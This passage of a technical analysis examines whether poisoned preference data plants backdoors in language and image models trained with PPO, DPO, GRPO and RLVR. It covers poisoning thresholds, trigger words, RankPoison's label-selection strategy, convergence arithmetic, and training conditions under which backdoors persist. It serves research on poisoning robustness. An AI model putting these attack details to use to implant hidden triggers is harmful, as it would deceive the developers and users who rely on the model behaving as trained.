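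Small policies can learn a backdoor from a poisoned reward model. Shi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 policy that did so almost perfectly, on a task with only two one-word answers. Qwen 1.7B has the capacity to store this particular behaviour, since Sanderson and colleagues planted it there with poisoned DPO data. If size is responsible for the apparent resistance, it must affect how PPO transfers the preference from the reward model to the policy.

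The reward model may have changed along with the policy. Sanderson and colleagues scored each policy's responses with a clean reward model built from the same base model. If they built the poisoned ones in the same way, the 1.7B policy also learned from the smallest reward model, which may have given that policy's responses a smaller margin. Rando and Tramèr avoided this problem by training both sizes of policy against 7B reward models.

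A low base rate probably doesn't explain the 1.7B result. If SFT planted the backdoor as strongly as Sanderson and colleagues report for their 2% setting, the policy complied with most triggered requests when PPO began, then lost the behaviour even though the poisoned preference data was meant to reward it. A weak reward margin or strong interference from training on ordinary prompts could cause that loss. Scoring the 1.7B policy's triggered rollouts with its own poisoned reward model would help distinguish these two causes.

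## Whether the training runs had converged

A run has converged when further training no longer changes the policy's behaviour. If a policy lacks the backdoor at the end of a run, PPO might never have taught it to that policy, or the run might have stopped too soon, in which case the apparent resistance would disappear with more training. The exact solution of the objective, given earlier, lets us calculate what a converged policy would do and which explanations for the missing backdoor would still apply after unlimited training.

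### What the optimum predicts

Sanderson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3. If the policy chooses between verse and prose on "heliotrope" prompts, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of verse by $e^{m/0.3}$, where $m$ is the reward margin. If the base rate of verse is 0.1%, its starting odds are 1 to 999. A margin of 2 points multiplies these odds by about 786, raising them to about 0.79 to 1, or a probability of 44%.

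| Base rate | Final rate, margin of 1 | Final rate, margin of 2 | Final rate, margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 44% | 96% |
| 1% | 22% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 60% | 98% | 99.9% |

A small margin or a low base rate can therefore keep the backdoor rare no matter how long training lasts. With a margin of 1 point and a base rate of 0.1%, a fully converged policy would still answer in prose 97% of the time.

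The formula does not include the trigger's frequency. The objective is an average over prompts, and an ideal policy could maximise each prompt's term separately. Putting the trigger in 3% of prompts instead of 5% changes the weight of the triggered terms but not the policy that maximises them. If the trigger's rarity hinders the backdoor, the cause must be limited training or interference from ordinary prompts through shared parameters.

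The margin needed to raise verse from 0.1% to 50% depends heavily on $\beta$. It is about 2.1 points at $\beta = 0.3$, but only 0.35 points at $\beta = 0.05$, the default in *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a tool in its open-source library TRL. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes PPO runs on Anthropic's preference data with $\beta = 0.001$, where 0.007 points would be enough. With a penalty that weak, almost any consistent margin would eventually produce the backdoor, so its absence would suggest that the run had stopped before converging.

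The calculation makes several simplifications. It treats all verse answers as having one score and all prose answers as having another. If the scores within each group follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations $s_v$ for verse and $s_p$ for prose, the margin in the formula becomes

$$m_{\text{eff}} = m + \frac{s_v^2 - s_p^2}{2\beta}$$

where $m$ is now the difference between the two averages. Suppose verse leads by 2 points on average, but prose scores vary more ($s_p = 1$, $s_v = 0.5$). The effective margin falls to 0.75 points and the final rate from 44% to about 1%, because the policy can earn more by moving towards the best prose.

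The formula also assumes that the network can treat every prompt separately, and it omits the extra supervised loss that Rando and Tramèr used.

A real run approaches the optimum unevenly. Suppose that, under the earlier rule for plain gradient steps without a KL penalty, raising verse from 0.1% to 50% takes $N$ exposures. Verse is then at only 0.2% after half of $N$, 1.1% after 90%, 13% after 99%, and 99% after 110%. A researcher who stopped at 90% of $N$ would see an almost flat curve near 1% and could easily mistake it for convergence.

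### The second pass at 3%

Rando and Tramèr's standard attack failed at a 3% poisoning rate after one pass of PPO and succeeded after two. The policy had therefore not converged after the first pass, so the failure at 3% was an intermediate result.

The backdoor after two passes at 3% was still weaker than after one pass at 5%, despite more exposures, possibly because the 3% reward model had a smaller margin. In the table above, lowering the margin from 3 points to 2 cuts the final rate from 96% to 44% when the base rate is 0.1%. The 3% policy could have been leveling off at a lower rate or still improving when the second pass ended.

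A third pass would help distinguish between these explanations. If the backdoor kept growing, the two-pass run was too short. If it levelled off below the strength seen at 5%, a weaker margin would be the more likely cause.

The 5% threshold is a result for one pass over this dataset. Rando and Tramèr report a second pass only at 3%, and only for the 7B policy. One pass also failed at 4%, but a second would very probably have worked there too, because it would have supplied about 3,400 exposures and used a reward model that had reversed further than the one at 3%. Nobody knows whether two passes would be enough at 1%, or ten at 0.5%.

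### Longer answers as the planted behaviour

Wang and colleagues planted a harmless preference for longer answers, which could raise costs for users who pay by the token. Their policy was LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 clean instruction examples. They trained the reward model on the harmlessness labels in a public dataset of 330,000 preference pairs, after flipping 5% of the labels.

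Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, selects which labels to flip. It starts with pairs in which the rejected response is longer. From these it keeps the pairs whose two responses get the closest scores from a clean reward model, so that flipping them does little damage to safety, and then flips those with the largest difference in length. For the backdoor version, the prompt must also contain the trigger "How", which occurs naturally in fewer than a quarter of the prompts. Wang and colleagues compared RankPoison with flipping suitable pairs at random.

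The table's reward-model column gives the share of test pairs in which the longer response scored higher, before and after poisoning. The last two columns compare the poisoned policy's answers with those of a policy trained on clean labels.

| Attack | Test prompts | Reward model favours longer response | Change in average length | Answers longer than the clean policy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, random flips | All | 41.5% → 46.1% | +10.4 tokens | 57.1% |
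| No trigger, RankPoison | All | 41.5% → 50.2% | +22.5 tokens | 73.1% |
| "How", random flips | With "How" | 32.9% → 58.6% | +1.8 tokens | 45.9% |
| "How", RankPoison | With "How" | 32.9% → 64.8% | +15.6 tokens | 70.15% |
| "How", random flips | Without "How" | 43.6% → 44.0% | −1.0 tokens | 37.6% |
| "How", RankPoison | Without "How" | 43.6% → 44.3% | +8.8 tokens | 54.37% |

The random flips show a gap between reward model and policy much like Rando and Tramèr's. When the flips had no trigger, a shift of 4.5 percentage points in the reward model came with answers 10 tokens longer. When the flips all involved "How", the reward model shifted by almost 26 points on those prompts, but the answers grew by less than 2 tokens. The preference that applied to all prompts transferred much better than the apparently stronger one that applied to a minority of them. The optimum does not depend on how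 common the prompts are, so this suggests that the runs were too short or that training on other prompts interfered.

RankPoison also lengthened the policy's answers to prompts without the trigger word "How", by 8.8 tokens, even though the reward model's preference for length on those prompts hardly changed. Training on "How" prompts evidently affected the policy's answers to other prompts, as we would expect if the policy uses the same weights for both.

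These comparisons are rough because ranking accuracy does not measure the margin, and chance may have affected individual runs. The random "How" attack left the reward model almost unchanged on other prompts, but only 37.6% of the policy's answers to those prompts were longer than the clean policy's. Identical answers count as not longer, which could explain part of the shortfall from 50%. Even so, the low figure is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

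RankPoison failed at a 1% poisoning rate and needed at least 3% to work. Wang and colleagues ran this test without a trigger, so every rollout exposed the policy to the poisoned reward. Any policy also already writes answers of different lengths, so neither rare triggers nor a low base rate explains the failure well. More likely, flipping so few preference labels barely changed the reward model's scores.

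All these results come from one pass of PPO. That is the default in Safe-RLHF, the library that Rando and Tramèr also used. When Wang and colleagues trained for two or three passes, the answers became longer and were harmful less often. They conclude that longer PPO training makes a model more vulnerable to this attack. They mention no unpoisoned runs with as many passes, so ordinary PPO training could explain some of the increase in answer length. Still, one pass was again too short to show the attack's full strength.

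The number of epochs used to train the reward model also varied. One epoch produced the strongest preference for longer responses on the test pairs but the shortest answers after PPO, while two epochs produced the longest answers. One epoch may have been enough to rank the responses correctly without separating their scores much. But three epochs produced shorter answers than two, so score margins that grow with training would not explain the whole pattern. A reward model that overfits its training pairs might score the policy's own text less accurately.

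One pass can be enough when the behaviour is easy to learn and every prompt gives the policy a chance to learn it. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels to favour exclamation marks, again without a trigger. Exclamation marks appeared at a rate of 76.31% in the poisoned policy's responses and 1.70% in the clean policy's. If the policy's base rate was close to 1.70%, the odds of an exclamation mark rose by a factor of about 186. The formula then gives an effective margin of at least $5.2\beta$, or 1.6 points at $\beta = 0.3$.

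### Checkpoints in the combined attack

Sanderson and colleagues show results after 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 PPO steps, but they report training for a single epoch, which should take only about 2,660 steps. The discrepancy probably arises because an epoch in PPO can mean either a pass over the prompts or a pass over a batch of rollouts already collected. Hugging Face's library defaults to three passes over the prompts and four over each batch.

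If "one epoch" refers to the batch and the number of passes over the prompts stayed at three, the run would take about 7,980 steps. With checkpoints every 2,500 steps, the last would be at step 7,500, as reported. With 5% of the preference data poisoned, the policy would have had about 6,000 exposures by then. Alternatively, Sanderson and colleagues may have made one pass over the prompts, reused each batch four times and counted every gradient step. That run would take about 10,600 steps, and the policy would have had only about 1,500 exposures by step 7,500. They do not say that they used this library, so both reconstructions are guesses.

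The difference affects how to interpret their finding that poisoning the reward model alone produced almost no compliance. Rando and Tramèr's policy developed a backdoor at 3% after about 2,550 exposures. If 6,000 exposures at 5% failed to produce one, the run was probably not too short, and a low base rate or small margin becomes a more plausible explanation. If there were only 1,500 exposures, the policy may have needed more training.

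In the combined attack, the backdoor from SFT seems to have survived because the poisoned reward model rewarded it, not because PPO was slow to remove it. With a clean reward model, triggered responses scored the same as the clean baseline at every checkpoint shown, so the backdoor was gone by step 2,500. With a poisoned reward model, the larger policies still had it at later checkpoints.

However, none of these checkpoint series covers a policy that had clean earlier training but a poisoned reward model. Such a policy would have to discover the behaviour, which could take much longer.

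Sanderson and colleagues reduced the learning rate linearly during PPO, which also makes late checkpoints harder to interpret. If it reached zero at step 7,500, the first third of the run would account for 56% of the learning rate summed over all steps, the middle third for 33% and the last third for 11%. The policy might hardly change between the last two checkpoints only because its updates had become small. Training for longer with a constant learning rate would show whether it had converged.

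The 1.7B policy lost its SFT backdoor even with a poisoned reward model, and more training would probably not have restored it. If the policy initially complied with 90% of triggered requests, the reward model would have to score refusals at least 1.5 points higher than compliant answers for compliance to fall below 5% at the optimum with $\beta = 0.3$. A reward model that had fully learned the attacker's preference would instead score compliant answers higher. Either that preference had not carried over to the policy's own responses, or training on ordinary prompts had outweighed it.

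### How to show convergence

Hugging Face's library records the average reward-model score, the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the objective that combines them. According to its documentation, this objective should keep rising if training is working. These averages cover all prompts, so they can easily hide a backdoor.

In the case above with a margin of 2 points and a base rate of 0.1%, the optimum for verse is 44%. By the time training reaches it, the average score on triggered prompts has risen by 0.88 points and the KL divergence by about 2.4. If 3% of prompts contain the trigger, the averages over all prompts rise by only 0.026 and 0.07. With one response to each of 128 prompts and a standard deviation of 1 point in the scores, a single batch average varies randomly by about 0.09 points, more than three times the change in score.

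Researchers should plot score, KL divergence and the frequency of the planted behaviour separately for prompts with the trigger and the same prompts without it. Some prompts should come from the training set and others should be new, because the policy could learn the backdoor on training prompts without generalising it. Sampling several responses per prompt would show the planted behaviour becoming more likely before greedy decoding did.

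Even a flat curve may only mean that a rare behaviour has not yet taken off. The exact solution provides a more direct test. For a verse and a prose answer to the same triggered prompt, calculate

$$\Delta = m - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{verse})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{verse})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{prose})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{prose})}\right]$$

At the optimum, $\Delta$ is zero. If the margin is 2 points and training has raised the log-odds of verse by only 1, $\Delta$ is 1.7, so most of the incentive to learn verse remains. Researchers can supply both answers and calculate their probabilities, so the policy does not have to write the verse. They would need to average over many pairs, since one unusual text could be misleading. If $\Delta$ stayed well above zero through a much longer run with a constant learning rate, interference from other prompts would become a more likely explanation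 than too little training.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a plateau in a different kind of training, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Training accuracy for its 4B model rose from 7.1% at the first step to 41.3% at step 50, then levelled off at 50–54% after about 150 steps. The tested model came from step 460, well into this plateau. Average accuracy can show when a skill used on every problem has stopped improving, but it could stay flat while a behaviour tied to a rare trigger was still spreading.

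Checks on held-out prompts can also miss a growing backdoor. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training language models, includes reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. Its developers tracked the training reward and response length, and every five steps they scored responses to a separate set of prompts. If a backdoor's trigger never appeared in that set, those scores would not show the backdoor growing.

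### Run length in recent training

A single pass by Rando and Tramèr produced about 42,500 rollouts if the policy wrote one response per prompt. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used 128 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt, so its 460 updates produced about 471,000 rollouts, eleven times as many. PPO runs with learned reward models can also be longer than that single pass. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* reports about 420 updates with a batch size of 256, or roughly 107,500 rollouts, and Hugging Face's benchmark for its PPO code used a million. If 3% of prompts contained the trigger, a million rollouts would include about 30,000 exposures to it, compared with 1,280 in Rando and Tramèr's single pass.

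But more rollouts do not necessarily move the policy further, because extra responses to the same prompt mainly reduce noise. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* made similar numbers of updates at the same learning rate of $10^{-6}$, despite a fourfold difference in rollouts. Rando and Tramèr's pass would have taken about 330 updates with batches of 128. Measured in updates, their run was not unusually short, though the algorithms and learning rates may differ too much for a close comparison.

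Some recent recipes also drop the KL penalty. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, lists a KL coefficient of zero for both reinforcement learning stages, with eight responses per prompt. Without the penalty, the optimum is the response with the highest score. A small margin or low base rate could still slow the learning of a backdoor, but would no longer limit its final strength. Any lasting protection in such a poisoned run would have to come from stopping early, interference from other prompts, or a base rate so low that the policy never tries the behaviour.

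### The cost of training for longer

Developers have good reasons to stop training before the policy maximizes reward, because it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Rando and Tramèr tuned the number of training iterations partly to keep the responses readable, so the backdoor may not have finished developing when training stopped.

Degenerate text would also complicate a longer test of the backdoor. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for responses that fail to end properly, which would discourage the endless repetition seen in some of Rando and Tramèr's policies. Training can also harm other abilities, and *Rufus-Air* reports that training on the unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's preference data noticeably damaged the model's coding.

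Wang and colleagues found little sign of damage in their standard one-pass run. GPT-4 rated the poisoned policy's answers more helpful than the clean policy's on 17.78% of questions and less helpful on 11.61%, with ties on the rest. The two policies also had almost identical perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, at 5.80 and 5.81. But they measured perplexity on reference answers written by GPT-4, so the test could miss repetition in the policies' own writing. They report neither helpfulness ratings nor perplexity for the two- and three-pass runs.

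## Whether the loss is peculiar to PPO

Even if PPO can learn a backdoor with more training or a higher base rate, it might still need more poisoned labels than other methods under the same conditions. If so, a method that skips the reward model or the rollouts should learn the backdoor more easily from the same data.

### The case for real robustness

Three groups have found that poisoned preference labels have only a weak effect under PPO. Rando and Tramèr saw no universal backdoor below 5% poisoning after one pass, and Sanderson and colleagues got almost no compliance at 5% with clean SFT data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares backdoors planted through SFT, RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. RLHF produced the weakest backdoor of the three. That run followed Rando and Tramèr's recipe, with PPO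 and a 7B reward model trained on 5% poisoned data.

Under PPO, the attacker can influence the policy only through scores on text that the policy writes. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that this two-stage structure removes the advantage that attackers would gain against other methods by choosing their pairs carefully. This is plausible because a pair that strongly affects the reward model may have little effect on the scores of the policy's own responses. That would explain why, by their account, careful selection did not help Rando and Tramèr's attack.

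Guo and colleagues' run adds less support than it seems to. For this comparison they trained only on poisoned examples, in sets of 50, 100 or 200. If PPO used 200 prompts and the model wrote one response to each, a single pass gave 200 exposures, far fewer than the roughly 1,280 with which Rando and Tramèr's attack failed at 3%. The appendix also describes running PPO on the prompts used for the reward model, so the size of the run is unclear. The attacks also differed, since the RLVR attack used prompts chosen because similar models sometimes already complied with them, while the RLHF attack added one trigger word to random conversations.

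### What the DPO comparison measured

DPO is a natural point of comparison because it aims at the same optimum as PPO. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with each score replaced by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the form that the score takes in the exact solution, apart from a term that cancels:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

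The policy trains directly on both responses in each pair, including the attacker's.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for the attack to work on DPO. They took the 4% figure for PPO from Rando and Tramèr and did not measure it themselves. The 0.5% figure depends on choosing which labels to flip. They first trained a DPO policy on clean data, calculated the difference inside the brackets above for every pair, and flipped the labels on the pairs where it was largest.

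The table shows how much the trigger changed the clean reward model's harmfulness measure after five passes of DPO. Higher numbers mean more harm.

| Model | 0.5%, random pairs | 0.5%, selected pairs | 4%, random pairs | 4%, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

Flipping a random 0.5% of pairs had almost no effect on any model. Rando and Tramèr's main experiments also flipped random pairs, so the random columns are the fair comparison with their threshold. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, saying that random poisoning compromises both methods at around 4% to 5% and that DPO showed no additional vulnerability.

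They also ran PPO themselves at a 10% poisoning rate, with random pairs and $\beta = 0.1$ for both methods. The reward model and PPO each got one pass, and DPO got two to make up for having no separate reward model. The clean reward score shifted by similar amounts under the two methods. But 10% is twice Rando and Tramèr's threshold, so two methods with different thresholds could both have shown a strong backdoor at that rate.

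The remaining evidence for a difference is that selecting which pairs to poison helped attacks on DPO but apparently not on PPO. However, the selection methods differed. Rando and Tramèr ranked pairs with a separate clean reward model, while Pathmanathan and colleagues used a clean copy of the model they were attacking. The second method assumes the attacker knows a lot about the target model, and its choices do not always carry over to other models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

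Training length also differed. With 0.5% selected pairs, GPT-4 rated the Llama 2 model's harmfulness at 2.09 out of 5 after two passes, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs, and the rating reached 3.42 only after five. Gemma already had a clear backdoor after two passes, so training length doesn't explain the whole result, but Rando and Tramèr gave PPO only one pass in their main experiments. A fair test would give both methods the same selected pairs and starting model, then train each until its behaviour on triggered prompts stopped changing.

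### Learned preferences that do not become behaviour

A poisoned preference can also fail to show up in a model's writing when training doesn't use PPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies poisoned data that improves a model's benchmark scores, so that developers have a reason to use it. With SFT, the backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of held-out triggered prompts at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. An appendix tests DPO.

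For that test, they took two public models already fine-tuned on Anthropic's data, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and ran one pass of DPO with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence rather than a fixed string. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the negativity.

| Model | Chosen response more probable, before DPO | After DPO | Negative view of AI on held-out prompts, before DPO | After DPO |
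|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned to rank almost every poisoned pair as the attacker wanted, yet Qwen expressed the negative view on only 7% of new prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains the relative probability of two responses, not the absolute probability of the attacker's text.

For example, suppose that on a "heliotrope" prompt, a particular verse answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and a particular prose answer with 10%. DPO then lowers the verse to 0.05% and the prose to 0.01%. The verse is now five times as probable as the prose, up from a hundredth as probable, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.43. By that measure the model has learned the preference, but it is half as likely as before to write the verse. The lost probability has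 gone to other answers, which may all be in prose.

The gap under DPO resembles the one between Rando and Tramèr's reward models and policies. In both cases, a test on pairs shows a nearly complete change, but the text the model generates shows much less. Rollouts, reward-model size and PPO's clipping cannot cause the gap under DPO, because DPO has none of them. Some of the apparent loss under PPO may therefore come from assuming that success on pairs predicts behaviour.

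The comparison also has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues measured the preference on training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts, so some of the gap could be ordinary failure to generalise. They also ran each configuration only once. DPO can transmit a backdoor well too, as the table of selected pairs shows and as Sanderson and colleagues found with poisoned DPO data. Transfer under DPO varies widely with the model, the trigger and the planted behaviour, so there is no single DPO threshold to compare with PPO's.

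### Online training of image models

If sampling from the policy protected it against a poisoned reward model, other reinforcement learning methods that sample from the policy should be resistant too. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests this on image generators with an attack called BadReward. It compares a version of DPO for images with GRPO, which trains a model on images it generates, as PPO trains a language model on text it generates.

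The attacker controlled 2% of the preference pairs and nothing else. The developer trained the reward model on these pairs and honest ones, then used it in GRPO. Each trigger was an ordinary word or phrase, such as "fruit", and the attacker wanted it to make a particular feature, such as a strawberry, appear in the image. The poisoned reward models preferred images with the attacker's feature in 88% to 100% of test pairs.

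The table shows how often the feature appeared in images made from triggered prompts, for four of the six goals.

| Trigger and feature | SDXL, before | After GRPO | After DPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5, before | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fruit", strawberry | 9.4% | 85.9% | 78.9% | 6.3% | 89.8% | 96.9% |
| "CEO", bald | 4.8% | 62.5% | 53.9% | 9.4% | 64.8% | 92.2% |
| "old", eyeglasses | 26.6% | 84.4% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 87.5% | 92.2% |
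| "cat", anime style | 3.9% | 53.1% | 82.8% | 0% | 2.0% | 15.6% |

In most cases, online training turned a feature that appeared in fewer than 10% of images into one that appeared in most of them. Duan and colleagues say that the training loop amplifies the corruption, because the same skewed reward model scores new images at every step. This fits the rise from the starting rate, but it doesn't show that online training is more vulnerable than DPO. Across all 12 combinations of model and goal, the feature appeared in an average of 67% of images after GRPO and 73% after DPO, and the rate was higher after DPO in eight of the 12.

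The one clear failure under GRPO, anime-style cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5, fits the base-rate explanation. The model produced none in 256 images before the attack, so GRPO had almost nothing to reward. SDXL started at 3.9% and reached 53.1%. A weak reward signal is a less likely cause, because the reward models' preference for eyeglasses was only moderately stronger than their preference for anime cats, and the eyeglasses goal reached 87.5%. DPO did somewhat better on the anime cats, since it trains on images the attacker supplies, but still reached only 15.6%.

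These conditions favoured the attacker more than Rando and Tramèr's did. GRPO drew four images per prompt and compared them with each other, which removes score differences between prompts. When choosing target features, Duan and colleagues checked how often the model already produced them, and most were harmless details that the model had not been trained to avoid. Their main text does not specify how often the trigger words appeared during reinforcement learning. If most of the prompts contained one, few ordinary prompts would have counteracted the backdoor. The result shows that a reward model trained on data that is 2% poisoned can steer a policy that learns only from its own samples, but not that it would do so when the opposite behaviour is rewarded on 98% of the prompts.

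### A backdoor without a poisoned reward

In Guo and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker had no influence over the reward. The developer trained language models with GRPO on mathematics, science or programming problems, and an unmodified program checked the answers. The attacker added 200 prompts, each combining a solvable problem with a harmful request so that a model that refused would usually also leave the problem unanswered and earn no reward. The trigger was a long set of instructions rather than a single word.

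The 200 prompts made up about 2% of the training data on average. The share was closer to 2.4% for the mathematics set of 8,000 problems, although the abstract says less than 2%. With eight responses per prompt and five passes, the policy had about 8,000 exposures, compared with roughly 2,130 in Rando and Tramèr's successful run at 5%.

Attack success rose from 14% to 69% on average across five models and three kinds of problem. An attack counts as successful if any of eight sampled responses to a test prompt is harmful, so the rate per response is lower. After Qwen2.5 7B was trained on mathematics, its attack success rose from 13.9% to 67.1%, while its average score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35. Both increases are large, but a test using greedy decoding might have shown a smaller one.

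GRPO's clipping range in these runs was 0.8 to 1.2, the same range Schulman and colleagues suggested for PPO, so clipping alone does not keep a rare backdoor out. The way GRPO scales rewards within each group also helped the attacker. Suppose one of eight responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful response gets an advantage of about 2.6. It would get the same advantage if its reward were 0.1. A small reward margin could hold back a backdoor under PPO, but it does not do so here as long as at least one response in the group succeeds.

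Guo and colleagues used other models to find prompts that sometimes produced both a correct answer and a harmful response. When they skipped this check, attack success on one benchmark fell from 59.0% to 9.3%, close to the model's 2.0% before training. When they kept the check but no longer favoured prompts with the most varied outcomes, attack success fell to 42.6%. These results match Razin and colleagues' account, in which a policy learns little from prompts where all of its responses earn the same reward.

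The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share. Training on the 200 poisoned prompts alone gave Qwen2.5 7B an attack success rate of 66.5%, almost the same as mixing them with 8,000 mathematics problems. For PPO, Rando and Tramèr had concluded that the share mattered more. Two differences between the set-ups can explain this. Under RLHF, a higher poisoning rate also strengthens the reward model's reversed preference, whereas an answer checker does not change with the data. Rando and Tramèr's ordinary prompts also trained the policy to refuse harmful requests, which mathematics problems do not.

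Guo and colleagues also found that the backdoor generalized more widely after RLVR than after SFT on the same number of examples. On tasks unlike the training data, attack success was 81.9% for RLVR and 38.9% for SFT, although SFT did better on familiar tasks. This agrees with Rando and Tramèr's comparison of PPO with SFT. Reinforcement learning may therefore make a backdoor harder to implant, but let it affect a wider range of tasks once implanted.

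The experiment used no preference labels or reward model, so it doesn't show whether flipped labels at 2% would affect a policy trained with PPO. It does show that a policy can learn a behaviour from rare triggered prompts when the reward is clear, the behaviour already appears in some samples, and the other prompts do not train against it.

### What theory supports

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many preference pairs an attacker must add to push a model to a chosen target policy. Their main comparison favours DPO, which becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF the further the target is from the starting policy. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the 0.5% and 4% figures.

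In the simplest case, the attacker supplies all the data, and the reward model and the policy use the same features. Each method's loss includes a penalty on large parameters with the same weight $\lambda$ (for DPO, on their distance from the starting policy's). Let $d$ be the distance between the parameters of the starting policy and those of the target. If the attacker must come very close to the target, Nika and colleagues' bounds reduce to about

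$$n_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\lambda d^2}{0.28} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{RLHF}} \lesssim \frac{\lambda \beta^2 d^2}{0.28}$$

The factor $\beta^2$ appears because the reward parameters that produce the target are $\beta$ times the required change in the policy's parameters. At $\beta = 0.1$, an attack on RLHF would need at most about a hundredth as many pairs. But this advantage comes from applying the same penalty to parameters on different scales, and dividing the reward model's $\lambda$ by $\beta^2$ would remove the advantage.

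When clean data exists, the lower bound for DPO is informative only if $\lambda d^2/0.28$ exceeds the number of clean pairs. For a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's, $\lambda d^2$ would have to exceed about 11,800. Nika and colleagues consider large distances realistic because an attacker's target often differs greatly from the starting policy.

Their proofs assume that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features and that policies have a matching log-linear form. The attacker can add any pair whose two responses differ in exactly the required way, which allows much more freedom than flipping labels on existing text, a case they leave to future work. They also assume that both methods reach their exact optimum, so the proofs don't account for rollouts, exposures or stopping too early. The theory gives no reason to expect that putting a reward model between the labels and the policy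 is protective in itself, but it leaves open whether PPO's imperfect optimisation is protective.

Some decision problems resist poisoned rewards, whichever standard algorithm the learner uses. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies them for linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear in known features. In the paper's terms, a problem is attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow a target policy almost all the time, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. To keep the total change that small, the attacker must leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged and make the alternatives look worse. The test is to find the largest lead, $\epsilon^*$, that such changes can give the target actions over every alternative.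 The problem is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*$ is positive.

A one-step example shows how an attack can be impossible. Suppose the reward for an answer is a single number $\theta$ times a feature of the answer, which is 0.5 for verse and 1 for prose. With $\theta = 0.8$, verse earns 0.4 and prose earns 0.8. An attacker who wants verse must keep its reward at 0.4, which fixes $\theta$ at 0.8 and the reward for prose at 0.8, so verse always trails by 0.4. If verse and prose had separate features, the attacker could succeed by lowering the reward for prose alone.

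The protection in this example comes from the features, so it would not be specific to PPO. It also seems unlikely to explain the results for language models. Rando and Tramèr's reward models reversed their preferences on triggered prompts while staying accurate on ordinary ones, so their features could distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also study a different kind of attacker, who watches each action during training and changes its reward, whereas a dishonest annotator acts once, before the reward model exists. They caution that their guarantee may not hold for a non-linear environment that a linear model only approximates. They define attackability for no-regret learners, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. A PPO run that starts with a base rate near zero and stops after one pass may end long before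 it behaves like such a learner.
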